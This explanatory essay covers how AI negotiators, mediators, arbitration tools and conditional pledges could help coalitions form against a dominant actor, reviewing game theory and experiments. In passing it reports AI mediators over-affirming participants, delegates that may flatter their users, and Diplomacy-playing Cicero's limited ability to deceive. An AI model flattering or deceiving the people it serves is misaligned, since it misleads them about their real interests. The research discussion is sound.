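# AI tools for building coalitions against a dominant actor: negotiation, conditional commitment and automated verification

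## Why is it hard for many actors to combine against a stronger one, and what could AI change?

A coalition is a group of actors who agree to act together against a stronger one, or independently of it. Examples include trade unions, buyers' clubs and defensive alliances between small states. The members often have more resources combined than their opponent, but many would-be coalitions never form or fall apart soon after forming. Philosophers and economists have studied why since at least the seventeenth century. A newer idea is that AI agents, programs that can search, bargain and act on someone's behalf, could do most of the organising for almost nothing.

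Suppose many people, firms or states each have a capable, obedient AI, one that does what its holder asks. A single dominant actor has more money, more computing power or a better model than any of the others, and wants control over them. The others may still have more than it does in total, so they could perhaps stop it if they acted together. Obedience removes the risk that an AI pursues aims of its own, but not the risk that the dominant actor uses its obedient AI to gain control.

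### Six obstacles

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes, David Hume observed that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share. Each can learn the other's mind, and each can see that the project dies if he backs out. A thousand neighbours will fail, Hume thought, for two reasons. They will struggle "to concert so complicated a design", and each will try to "lay the whole burden on others". The first is a cost of organising and the second is a matter of incentives, and a remedy for one may leave the other untouched. For judging AI tools it helps to cut more finely still:

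- Finding partners. People who would join have to learn that the others exist and want the same thing.
- Agreeing terms. Everyone may prefer some coalition to none and still quarrel over who leads, who pays and who gets what.
- Fear of acting alone. A member who moves first, or moves with too few others, bears the cost and gets nothing.
- Free-riding. A member lets the others do the work and enjoys the result.
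- Broken promises. A member who agreed in good faith gets a better offer later, perhaps from the dominant actor, and takes it.
- Undetected cheating. A member claims to be keeping the terms and isn't, so the others never get the chance to respond.

A small game shows why fear of acting alone is a problem even among actors who want the same thing. Three actors can each give up 2 points to move against the dominant actor. If all three act, the attempt succeeds and each receives 5 points, a net gain of 3. If only one or two act, the attempt fails and those who acted lose their 2 points. Anyone who holds back ends up with 0.

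Each of the three actors gains 3 by acting if the other two also act, but loses 2 if they hold back. Holding back yields 0 in both cases. "All act" and "none acts" are therefore both stable, because no actor gains by changing course alone. All three prefer "all act", but they can remain at "none acts" indefinitely.

Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on how confident each actor is in the others. If an actor thinks that each of the other two will act with probability *p*, independently, then acting is worth 5*p*² − 2 on average, which is positive only when *p* is above about 0.63. With the same payoffs but a coalition of ten, all of whom must act, the required confidence in each other member rises to about 0.90. With a hundred members, it is above 0.99. The dominant actor can raise the threshold further by threatening to take an extra 5 from anyone who joins a failed attempt. In the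 three-player case, this raises it from 0.63 to about 0.84. If the threat deters everyone, the dominant actor never has to carry it out.

Free-riding differs in that a member does better by holding back even when certain that the others will act, because the benefit arrives anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes coordination problems, where the obstacle is missing information, from collective action problems such as free-riding, where the obstacle is conflicting interests. Better communication alone could therefore move the three actors from "none acts" to "all act", but it would not stop free-riding, because free-riders already have the information they need. Real coalitions usually have some of both problems. People are afraid to join when there are too few members, and start to wonder why they should contribute when there are comfortably more than enough.

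### Transaction costs

Finding partners, agreeing terms, and checking and enforcing the agreement all take time and money. Economists call these transaction costs. The idea goes back to Ronald Coase, who wondered as a student why firms, in which managers tell people what to do, exist if prices coordinate an economy. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalls finding the answer by the summer of 1932. Using the market is itself costly, because somebody has to discover the prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect the goods and settle disputes. An exchange doesn't happen if these costs exceed the gains from it, and a firm forms where giving orders is cheaper than contracting. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, follows the economist Carl Dahlman in dividing transaction costs into search and information costs, bargaining and decision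 costs, and policing and enforcement costs.

A coalition may not form if organising it costs more than its members would gain. If 10,000 residents each lose £40 a year to a factory's smoke, but contacting, consulting and keeping track of the group costs £60 per resident, they won't organise, even though together they lose £400,000 a year. If the cost fell to £1 per resident, organising would clearly be worthwhile. Part of the cost comes from the size of the group. There are nearly 50 million pairs among 10,000 people, so they cannot all consult each other, but a mediator, meaning a person or AI system that hears all sides and proposes terms, needs only 10,000 conversations.

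Coase's account of the firm also suggests why the dominant actor starts ahead. It is one organisation and coordinates its parts by instruction, while its opponents have to contract with one another. A general fall in transaction costs should therefore help the opponents more, because they bear those costs. This is probably the best theoretical argument for optimism, but it leaves out AI's effect on the cost of management. In Coase's theory, a firm stops growing when organising one more activity internally costs as much as buying it outside. AI that makes management cheaper raises that limit, so a dominant actor can supervise more people and dominate more of them.

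Coase's list also doesn't really include free-riding or the fear of acting alone. Even if a thousand people could communicate instantly and for free, each might still prefer that somebody else contribute.

### The optimistic claim

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI delegate that knows their preferences in detail and negotiates for them. When a factory proposes to raise its emissions, the delegates of 10,000 residents form a bargaining coalition almost instantly and announce one collective price for accepting the pollution. Krier argues that diffuse interests lose today because organising them costs too much, and that removing this cost would give the residents what amounts to a digital union against concentrated wealth.

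Krier also sketches how such a group might settle on its price. Homeowners facing a developer each privately tell the software the least they would accept, and the software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Owners are supposed to do best by being honest, since an inflated figure may prevent a deal and everyone receives the same clearing price anyway. But if every owner has to consent, the one with the highest minimum sets the price and can gain by exaggerating. For owners who hold out for absurd sums, Krier proposes a recurring fee in proportion to the price they claim.

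Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do the activities behind transaction costs (learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance) at very low marginal cost. They also expect bargaining itself to change. People settle partly because they are busy or tired, whereas an agent is limited by computing power, so it can start talks much earlier, run many at once and keep them going for months.

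They study markets for things like jobs, homes and consumer goods, though, and leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. One reason for their caution is that many economists expected the internet to wipe out price differences between sellers by making search so easy, and that largely failed to happen. Another is congestion. When AI writes the cover letters, employers get too many applications and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Coalitions could have the same problem. If an AI delegate signs a pledge in a millisecond, the other members get very little evidence of a person's resolve, compared with a pledge that took that person an evening of meetings.

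The larger difficulty in applying Krier's argument to a dominant actor is enforcement. The residents can name a price because the law gives them a right that the factory has to buy. Krier says that courts must stand behind such deals, and he accepts that this fails for whoever holds political power, because they can promise restraint and later renege with nobody above them to enforce the promise. He proposes public records, which make expropriation more embarrassing, and automated auditing of government. These might restrain an actor that still cares about public opinion or the courts. Against one that doesn't, the coalition needs something to withhold, such as labour, money, data or armed support. Krier's argument is good support for the view that coalitions will become easy to form, but it offers much less evidence on whether they would win.

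### The proposed tools

The fullest list of tools is in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It describes six tools, five of which are directly relevant to obstacles listed above.

| Obstacle | Proposed tool | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding partners | Background networking | AI helpers search a registry of people's wants and offers, and alert likely partners | Data rich enough to match people is also useful for surveillance |
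| Agreeing terms | Fast facilitation | An AI interviews between 3 and 300 people privately, drafts a proposal and revises it after complaints | Members may lie to it or try to manipulate it |
| Agreeing terms | Automated negotiation | AI delegates bargain through a neutral mediator that can hear secrets without passing them on | Nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes talks need |
| Broken promises | Cheap arbitration | A neutral AI judge weighs the evidence and releases or withholds money that the parties deposited | Parties must believe it is neutral, and courts must respect its rulings |
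| Undetected cheating | Confidential monitoring | An AI auditor reads a member's private records and reports only on the agreed questions | It needs very high reliability, including against forged records |

The sixth tool, structured transparency, would let oversight bodies check an institution's public claims against its internal records. It is aimed more at the powerful than at coalition members, and would matter most where the dominant actor is a government. Forethought adds two supporting technologies: the delegates themselves, and "charter tech", which would forecast how a proposed set of rules might fail or fall into the wrong hands. A coalition could use charter tech when writing its own constitution.

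Forethought says some of the six tools are still far off. It ranks them roughly by how achievable they are with present technology, with facilitation first and confidential monitoring last. If that order is right, coalitions will become easy to form some time before they become easy to police. Forethought also concedes, citing impossibility theorems, that a party will sometimes do better by misleading the mediator, and that nobody has worked out how to make an AI delegate serve its user's real interests rather than flatter the user.

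None of the six tools directly addresses free-riding or the fear of acting alone. Facilitation might reduce that fear by showing members how many others are willing to act. An assurance contract, a pledge that binds its signers only once enough people have signed, is an older and more direct remedy. Forethought's list includes it only in passing, as a possible way to fund speculative matchmaking.

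These ideas have started to attract public money. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, cites both Krier and Shahidi and colleagues in its programme thesis. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) aims to build agents that can "mobilise, negotiate, and verify" for their users and enter into contracts with one another without an intermediary. One of its research interests is credible commitment, in which an agent uses cryptography or secure hardware to bind itself, verifiably, to a future action. This would guard against broken promises in advance, whereas arbitration only deals with them afterwards. ARIA treats coordination as a separate problem from making agents more intelligent or more faithful to their users, and thinks work on it can begin even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

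The programme has nearly £50 million for open-source tools, basic research and an Arena, a physical site in Britain where AI agents will run small organisations that trade with one another. Red teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to go live in early 2027. As of December 2026, the test that would come closest to showing how well such agents withstand determined opponents has not begun.

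### Two doubts

The dominant actor can buy all of these tools too, or soon will be able to. One reader objected to Krier on the Cosmos Institute's site that a world of contracts for everything might still favour the rich, because they would have better agents. Krier answered that the technology will become cheap for everyone, as phones did, and that governments can issue vouchers for agent services in the meantime. Everyone would then have an agent, but some agents could still be better than others. *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild's published response to Shahidi and colleagues, warns that platforms could restrict communication between agents and so keep their market power and most of the gains. A dominant actor that owned such a platform could also slow a coalition down without confronting it.

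The other doubt is that if strangers can join a coalition in moments, so can the opponent. Instead of joining, the opponent can bribe members or manipulate their delegates. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents make it harder to detect a single entity operating under many false identities. In the three-player game, if just one member pledges falsely and does not act, the two honest members still act and each lose 2.

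## Can AI negotiators find terms that many parties will accept?

A coalition whose members have found one another still has to agree on terms: who contributes what, who decides, and how a member can leave. Suppose ten hospitals all rent their records software from one dominant supplier and want to build a replacement together. Each has its own budget, deadline and list of essential features. If they bargain in the ordinary way, each will hide how much it could really pay. With an AI mediator, the talks would go roughly like this:

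1. An AI interviews each hospital separately about what it needs, what it could give up, and its outside option, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement.
2. The answers go to the mediator, which can use them but not repeat them.
3. The mediator searches for packages of terms that trade one issue against another.
4. It drafts a single text.
5. Each hospital objects in private.
6. The mediator revises the text, and repeats the last two steps if necessary.
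7. The people in charge of each hospital accept or refuse. Nothing binds them until they accept.

Much of the gain from AI negotiators should come from searching through possible packages of terms. Suppose one hospital puts 80 of its 100 points on paying less and 20 on an early launch, while another has the reverse priorities. Splitting both issues evenly gives each hospital 50 points, but giving the first a lower bill and the second an early launch gives each 80. Neither has to show the other its points, as long as both show them to the mediator. Ten yes-or-no issues make 1,024 possible packages, which is too many for a committee to go through but easy for a computer to search.

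### Tests of AI mediators

Researchers have tested most of these steps, usually with two people or a small group and without a powerful opponent trying to break the group up.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compares an AI with professional mediators at interviewing people to prepare them for a negotiation over several issues. People trusted the two about equally and felt about equally confident of reaching a good deal, and the AI estimated their priorities with 36% less error than the mediators did. The AI affirmed people too much at first, but rewriting its instructions reduced this from 36.6% to 16.8%, the human level. In a coalition, an interviewer that agrees with everything may pass on inflated demands.

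In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of Americans negotiated the sale of a web domain by text chat. In the treatment group, after a pair reached a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and drafted a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. Satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64 out of 7 in the treatment group, compared with 4.90 in a control group that kept its original deals. The AI kept the original price in 73 of the 75 drafts and mostly added terms that the pairs' own deals rarely contained, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer.

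The interview is well timed because it comes after the buyer and seller have fixed the price. Before then, a buyer who urgently needs the domain has good reason to hide this, because the seller would charge more. Afterwards, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, because the old deal stands unless both agree to change it. A coalition could copy this by signing a crude pact first and letting a mediator improve it. But the method depends on not reopening the price, and for the hospitals the equivalent of the price, who pays how much, may be the main dispute.

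Older negotiation software did much worse. In one trial that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. That software relied on numerical preferences that people had stated before the talks, and it made them reopen the bargaining themselves. With a language model, people only have a short chat and answer yes or no. It is harder to say how much better off the 65 pairs were, because Yang and Nyarko measured what people reported, not what the terms were worth to them. The control group also had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention.

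Disputes are harder to mediate when people are angry. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes an experiment in which 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Some had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator and some had none. The AI mediator suggested more trade-offs than the novices and did more to reduce negative emotion, but the evidence that it led to larger joint gains was only marginal. Both kinds of mediator could look up each side's stated priorities, which a real mediator would have to get them to reveal.

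For groups, the best evidence still comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which reports tests of Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Groups of about five each considered a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and every member wrote an opinion in private. One language model drafted many candidate statements for the group. A second predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used those predictions to pick a winner before anyone saw a draft. The members then ranked the leading statements themselves, wrote private criticisms of the winner and received a revised version.

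In 75 groups, members preferred the system's statements 56% of the time over ones by a fellow participant, who had some training and was promised a bonus for writing well. In other groups, people chose the revised statement over the original in 64% to 68% of cases. Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares on either side of the question, rose by about 8 percentage points, but it did not change among people who only read each other's opinions. The revised text gave dissenters' views a weight of about 36%, more than dissenters' average 29% share of a group.

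These are good results for drafting, objecting and revising, but they are weaker evidence about coalitions, because endorsing a paragraph about the voting age had no consequences for the participants and they had little reason to lie. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up, does consider lying. If the system weighed how strongly people felt, they could gain by exaggerating their dislike of an option. This is one argument for using rankings instead, though rankings only reduce the problem. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that any reasonable voting rule for three or more options either is sometimes vulnerable to strategic voting or makes one voter a dictator.

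Participants' time also limits AI mediation, because they have to read, write and come back for every round even though a mediator can read thousands of opinions. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate in their place. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) simulated whole coalitions forming around AI-drafted texts. Mediators that combined language models with a mathematical search for middle positions brought about agreement faster than simpler ones. However, the simulated members always reported their preferences truthfully, and the researchers left misreporting to future work.

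### When AI delegates do the bargaining

Members who don't trust a common mediator could each send an AI delegate instead. The best-known early example is Cicero, which researchers at Meta described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and then move simultaneously. A planning program predicted each player's moves and chose moves for Cicero and its prospective allies, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Across 40 anonymous online games against people, Cicero's average score was more than double its opponents' average.

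So an AI could already arrange alliances with people in 2022, at least in a game. But after about two dozen further games, Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) that Cicero won mainly through better tactics and was still limited in its ability to persuade and deceive. Cicero also made alliances to win for itself, which is closer to what a dominant actor would want from a negotiator than what a coalition would want.

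General-purpose language models have since replaced specialised systems like Cicero, and the published tests show some odd weaknesses. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model, bargain over a car sale with ten terms. In some runs, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The agents clearly took in the list, since by the middle of the talks roughly 70% or more of the priorities they attributed to the other side were right.

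The list didn't help the agents. When only the seller had it, the seller's result fell by 0.044 on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal), and the buyer's rose by 0.069. The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 22%. Sellers mostly used the list to give buyers what they wanted, and asked for little in return. The first price mentioned predicted the final price much better than either side's real priorities did. Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents write down something to give and something to ask for before every offer, but the deals became no more efficient.

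This counts against using the models as delegates but is fairly encouraging for using them as mediators. When each side had the other's list, the average distance from the nearest efficient deal (one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other) fell from 0.084 to 0.053. The models could work out what people want and combine it, as a mediator must, and their inability to hold out for a better price wouldn't matter in that role.

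Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found a similar problem in four small OpenAI models. In a house sale where the buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000, people settled at about $230,000. Two of the models settled at $225,000, which gives the buyer the entire gain, and none of the four responded consistently when the researchers changed either side's deadline or outside option. Terms that don't reflect outside options will not hold a coalition together, because a hospital that could manage alone expects a better deal than one that couldn't, and can leave if it doesn't get one.

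There is less evidence on bargaining among more than two parties. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, put 216 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips, which each player valued differently and in secret. AI agents then replayed the same games:

| Players | Share of the best possible total gain | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
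| People | 59% | Offered roughly even swaps |
| GPT-4o | 62% | Offered more than it asked for; other copies usually accepted |
| Program written for this game | 74–80% | Asked for more than it offered; others often refused |

The figures for people and GPT-4o come from the version with three kinds of chip, while the program's range covers all versions. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached only 42% to 45%. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Every group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment can't show how a generous delegate would fare against a greedy one. Albayaydh and Zhao also had agents try to divide goods fairly among three parties, but only 4.2% of the attempts succeeded, too few to be useful.

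People may not want to let an AI decide for them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) offered people in a multi-party bargaining game an AI advisor, a coach that commented on their plans, or a delegate whose moves they couldn't veto. According to Yang and Nyarko, participants preferred the advisor, although they did better with the delegate. Coalition members will probably insist on approving the terms themselves, even if they do worse as a result.

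### What private information costs

Better models should fix clumsy bargaining, but skill alone won't give anyone a reason to be honest about what they would accept.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a limit that applies however good the mediator is. A seller owns something that a buyer may want. Each knows privately what it is worth to them, the two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so that neither side can be sure in advance whether a trade makes sense. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

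- Each side does best by following the procedure honestly.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.
- A trade happens whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does.

In the standard example, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With perfect information, they would trade whenever *v* is above *c*. The gap *d* = *v* − *c* has density 1 − *d* when it is positive, so the average gain, counting pairs that don't trade as zero, is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Under the best procedure that meets the other three conditions, they trade only when the gap is at least 1/4. The average gain is then the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of the ideal.

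A simple sealed-bid procedure reaches that figure. Both sides write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at *v* writes 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller whose cost is *c* writes 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, the buyer writes about 0.48 and the seller about 0.52, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. Neither made a mistake, since a buyer who wrote the full 0.6, for example, would trade more often but overpay whenever a lower bid would also have won. The procedure loses 44% of the worthwhile trades but 16% of the value, because the lost trades are the ones with small gains.

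A perfectly discreet mediator doesn't avoid this problem, because the theorem also covers procedures that use a mediator. Yang and Nyarko accept the general point, citing earlier work in which adding a mediator did not by itself give rational parties a reason to disclose information.

A coalition could live with losing 16%. Large groups can do far worse. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a group deciding whether to pay for a shared project. They assumed that:

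- each member's benefit is private, and independent of the others' benefits;
- the total cost grows in proportion to the group;
- the cost per member is more than the least that a member might value the project;
- every member can refuse, and no outside money is available.

As the group grows, the chance that any procedure gets the project built falls towards zero, even when the project is almost certainly worth building. In a large group, a member's report of how much they value the project rarely changes the decision, but it can change how much they pay. Every member is therefore tempted to understate that value.

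Suppose the replacement software costs £40,000 per hospital, and its value to each hospital is equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £100,000. With two hospitals, the project is worth its total cost 68% of the time, but even the best possible procedure would get it built only about 40% of the time. With ten hospitals, the project is worth its cost 86% of the time and would get built about 3% of the time. With a hundred, it is almost always worth its cost but would almost never get built.

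These figures follow from how much a procedure can collect. A hospital with a high value can pretend to have a lower one, so the procedure has to give it a discount for reporting its true value. After these discounts, a hospital with value *v* (in thousands of pounds) adds only 2*v* − 100 on average to what the group can raise. This amount has to average at least 40 in the cases where the project goes ahead, so *v* has to average at least 70 in those cases. Two hospitals will often both have high values, but an average near 70 is rare among ten hospitals and extremely rare among a hundred.

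The result depends heavily on whether the cost grows with membership. If the software costs £400,000 however many hospitals join, then even under the best procedure they build it only about 3% of the time with ten members, but 57% of the time with a hundred and almost 90% with a thousand. So a large coalition should find it much easier to fund one lawsuit or one piece of shared software than something like a strike fund, where every new member adds to the cost. The result also depends on members being free to refuse. Governments avoid the problem by taxing people whether or not they agree, which a voluntary coalition can't do.

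One decent reply is that coalition members often deal with each other repeatedly. A hospital that pleads poverty at every meeting gets a reputation for it, and its partners can ask for evidence or leave it out next time. AI systems that keep good records could make the pattern easier to spot. But if a coalition fails to stop a dominant actor, its members may not get another chance to negotiate.

Another approach is to bundle issues. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, showed that private information causes very little inefficiency when people settle enough similar, independent questions together. Suppose the hospitals have 100 such questions to settle, and the mediator lets each hospital call only 20 of them vital. A hospital that exaggerates about one question uses up a claim it needs for another, so it does best to use its claims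 where they are true. AI makes it practical to negotiate 100 questions at once, but the mediator has to know roughly how often a question is vital. Bundling also doesn't help the hospitals decide whether to confront the supplier at all, because that is a single question that can't be split into many smaller ones.

The theorems also assume that participants are perfectly strategic, which people are not. In the chip game, people offered fairly even swaps to anonymous strangers. AI delegates vary more. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true value is the best strategy. In 30 trials each, one model always bid its exact value and the other did so only once, although its bids were usually close. A delegate's honesty may therefore depend on which model a member uses. Obedient AI also weakens this objection to the theorems, because an obedient delegate will exaggerate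 whenever its holder tells it to, without the embarrassment that might stop a person.

### Divisions that never settle

Some agreements would be unstable even if everyone were honest. Suppose any two of three firms can earn 300 by working together, and all three together also earn 300. If they take 100 each, two of them can leave and take 150 each. The firm left out can then offer one of the pair 200 and keep 100. That leaves the other member of the pair with nothing, and it can offer the firm getting 100 a split of 150 each.

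No division stops this, because any pair that received less than 300 would leave. If every pair received at least 300, the three pairs' shares would add up to at least 900. That total counts each firm twice, so the firms would need at least 450, but they have only 300. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group of members can improve on by leaving, and in this game it is empty.

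If the three firms together earned 450 or more, an equal split would be stable. A coalition in which every extra member adds a lot is therefore more stable than one with members to spare. But when the group needs every member, each can hold out for more, like the homeowners in Krier's scheme when every owner has to consent.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested whether language models form stable groups, meaning that no agent wants to switch to another group. Over 2,400 episodes, six agents built on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 chose which group to join for question-answering tasks. With plain instructions, 41.8% of episodes ended with stable groups. This rose to 73.2% when the instructions took the agents through each group's skills and coordination costs.

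That is a much weaker test than the three firms face. It only covers one agent moving alone, while the firms' trouble comes from two leaving together. Guo and colleagues also split each group's value equally, so the agents had no shares to bargain over. They estimated the values themselves, averaging the group's best scores on three skills and subtracting a coordination penalty of 0.15 × *k*^1.3 for a group of *k* agents. With the scores they give for their six agents, this formula makes every agent worth at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.20 per head in any group, so an agent that followed it would never join a coalition. The 73.2% probably reflects whether the agents gave consistent answers, which Guo and colleagues consider the main factor, more than whether they had found groups worth staying in.

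Easier negotiation could make an unstable division of the gains even less stable. People settle when they tire of talks, but AI delegates could look for a better offer every minute, and the dominant actor can make offers too. To stop members from switching repeatedly, the coalition would need a way to bind them to a deal before the next offer arrives.

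## How do conditional pledges work, and do they succeed?

An assurance contract is the simplest way to bind many people at once. Each person promises to contribute if enough others make the same promise, and owes nothing otherwise. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for example, backers pay only if a project reaches its target by the deadline. This appeals to coalitions because nobody has to go first and risk acting alone.

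In a basic contract, *N* people may sign. If at least *K* of them do, every signer pays a cost *c*, and the coalition achieves something worth *v* to all *N* people, including those who didn't sign. If fewer than *K* sign, the contract fails and nobody pays. The organiser may also promise every signer a refund bonus, *b*, if the contract fails.

| | *K* or more sign | Fewer than *K* sign |
|---|---|---|
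| Someone who signs gets | *v* − *c* | *b* |
| Someone who doesn't gets | *v* | 0 |

Suppose a coalition has ten possible members and needs all of them, so *N* = *K* = 10, with *v* = 3 and *c* = 2. If all ten sign, each gains 1. Without a bonus, a member who expects nobody else to sign gets 0 whether or not they sign, so "nobody signs" is a stable outcome. If signing takes even a little effort, that member does strictly better by staying out.

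Alex Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed the refund bonus as a remedy. With *b* = 0.2, a member who signs gets 0.2 if the contract fails and 1 if the other nine sign, while a member who stays out gets 0 in either case. Signing is now the better choice whatever the others do (a dominant strategy), so "nobody signs" is no longer stable. All ten sign, and the organiser never pays a bonus. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which prevents bank runs because depositors know they would get their money back.

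### When the coalition doesn't need everyone

A contract that needs all ten signatures is fragile. If each member independently fails to sign 5% of the time, through carelessness or spite, all ten sign only 60% of the time. At least eight sign 99% of the time, so a sensible organiser would set the threshold *K* below the group size *N*.

Free-riding then returns, because with *K* = 6, a member who expects six others to sign gets 3 by staying out and only 1 by signing. Tabarrok shows that the contract still succeeds in every stable outcome in which each member makes a definite choice, with exactly *K* members signing and the rest free-riding. But there are 210 ways to pick six signers out of ten, and every member would rather be one of the four who don't sign. Unless they can talk, they don't know who should sign.

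One way to model this confusion is to let each member sign with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Let *X* be the number who sign among the other *N* − 1. A member is indifferent between signing and staying out when

P(*X* ≥ *K* − 1)(*v* − *c*) + P(*X* ≤ *K* − 2)*b* = P(*X* ≥ *K*)*v*

The left side is a signer's expected payoff, which combines the net gain if at least *K* − 1 others sign with the bonus if fewer do. The right side is a free-rider's expected payoff, which is the full benefit if at least *K* others sign. For the two sides to be equal, the chance that one person's signature decides the outcome, multiplied by *v*, must equal the expected cost of signing minus the expected bonus.

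With three members, two of whom must sign, and the same *v*, *c* and *b* as before, the condition becomes (2*p* − *p*²) + 0.2(1 − *p*)² = 3*p*². This simplifies to 3.8*p*² − 1.6*p* − 0.2 = 0, so *p* is about 0.52 and the contract succeeds 53% of the time. Without the bonus, either *p* is 0.5 and the contract succeeds half the time, or *p* is 0 and nobody signs. In this tiny group, the bonus helps mostly by removing the solution in which nobody signs.

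It does more in a larger group. The same condition with ten members, six of whom must sign, gives:

| Bonus | Chance that each member signs | Chance of success | Average total bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 12% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 27% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 54% | 47% | 2.2 |

A small refund bonus more than doubles the chance of success, but even a bonus equal to a signer's net gain leaves that chance below 50%. Refund bonuses address the fear of acting alone well, but they only partly solve free-riding.

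A coalition can do better if it withholds the benefits from those who didn't sign. Tabarrok points out that signing is then a dominant strategy for any *K*. The ten hospitals could do this by licensing their new software only to signers. But they couldn't stop other hospitals from benefiting if the supplier cut its prices in response.

Private information also limits what these contracts can raise, as it did for mediators. In one of Tabarrok's examples, each person's value for the project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that person knows it. The most profitable contract for the organiser then needs about half the group to sign, and it fails half the time even if the project costs nothing. Tabarrok describes the expected profit as proportional to the size of the group, but under the paper's own formula, it grows with the square root of that size. With 100 people, the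 organiser can expect to collect about 2 for a project worth about 50 to the group. With 10,000 people, the organiser can expect about 20 for a project worth about 5,000. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these contracts therefore can't raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the project above some minimum.

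### Laboratory tests

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first experiment on these bonuses. In theory, if the total bonus is no more than the project's net value, the project always gets its funding and the organiser never pays a bonus. People responded to the bonus in the expected direction, but also departed from the theory in systematic ways.

The most informative results come from a later experiment in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021). Groups of ten students at Purdue University had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, and received that amount if the group reached the target, even if they had pledged nothing. Students could pledge as often as they liked but couldn't withdraw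 a pledge, and they saw all pledges immediately. Two projects with different bonus rules always ran at the same time.

| Refund bonus | Campaigns that reached the target | Average shortfall when they failed | Average bonuses paid per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of any pledge | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 | 13 |

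Both bonuses clearly beat no bonus, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. The early bonus cost less and also improved the timing of contributions. Students who could earn a bonus at any time tended to wait for each other. In their median campaign, only ten seconds remained when it first became worthwhile for one student to pay the rest alone, compared with about a minute under the early bonus.

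The early bonus could also pay for itself. If the project really cost 273 and the organiser kept the difference, the average return was 16.4 per campaign with the early bonus, 15.4 with no bonus and only 3.1 with the bonus for any pledge. The size of the early bonus also mattered, as only 49% of campaigns reached the target when it was 10%.

Even the best version failed a third of the time, although every project was worth much more to the group than it cost. Under all three rules, groups also succeeded less often later in the session, as students left more of their pledging to the last few seconds.

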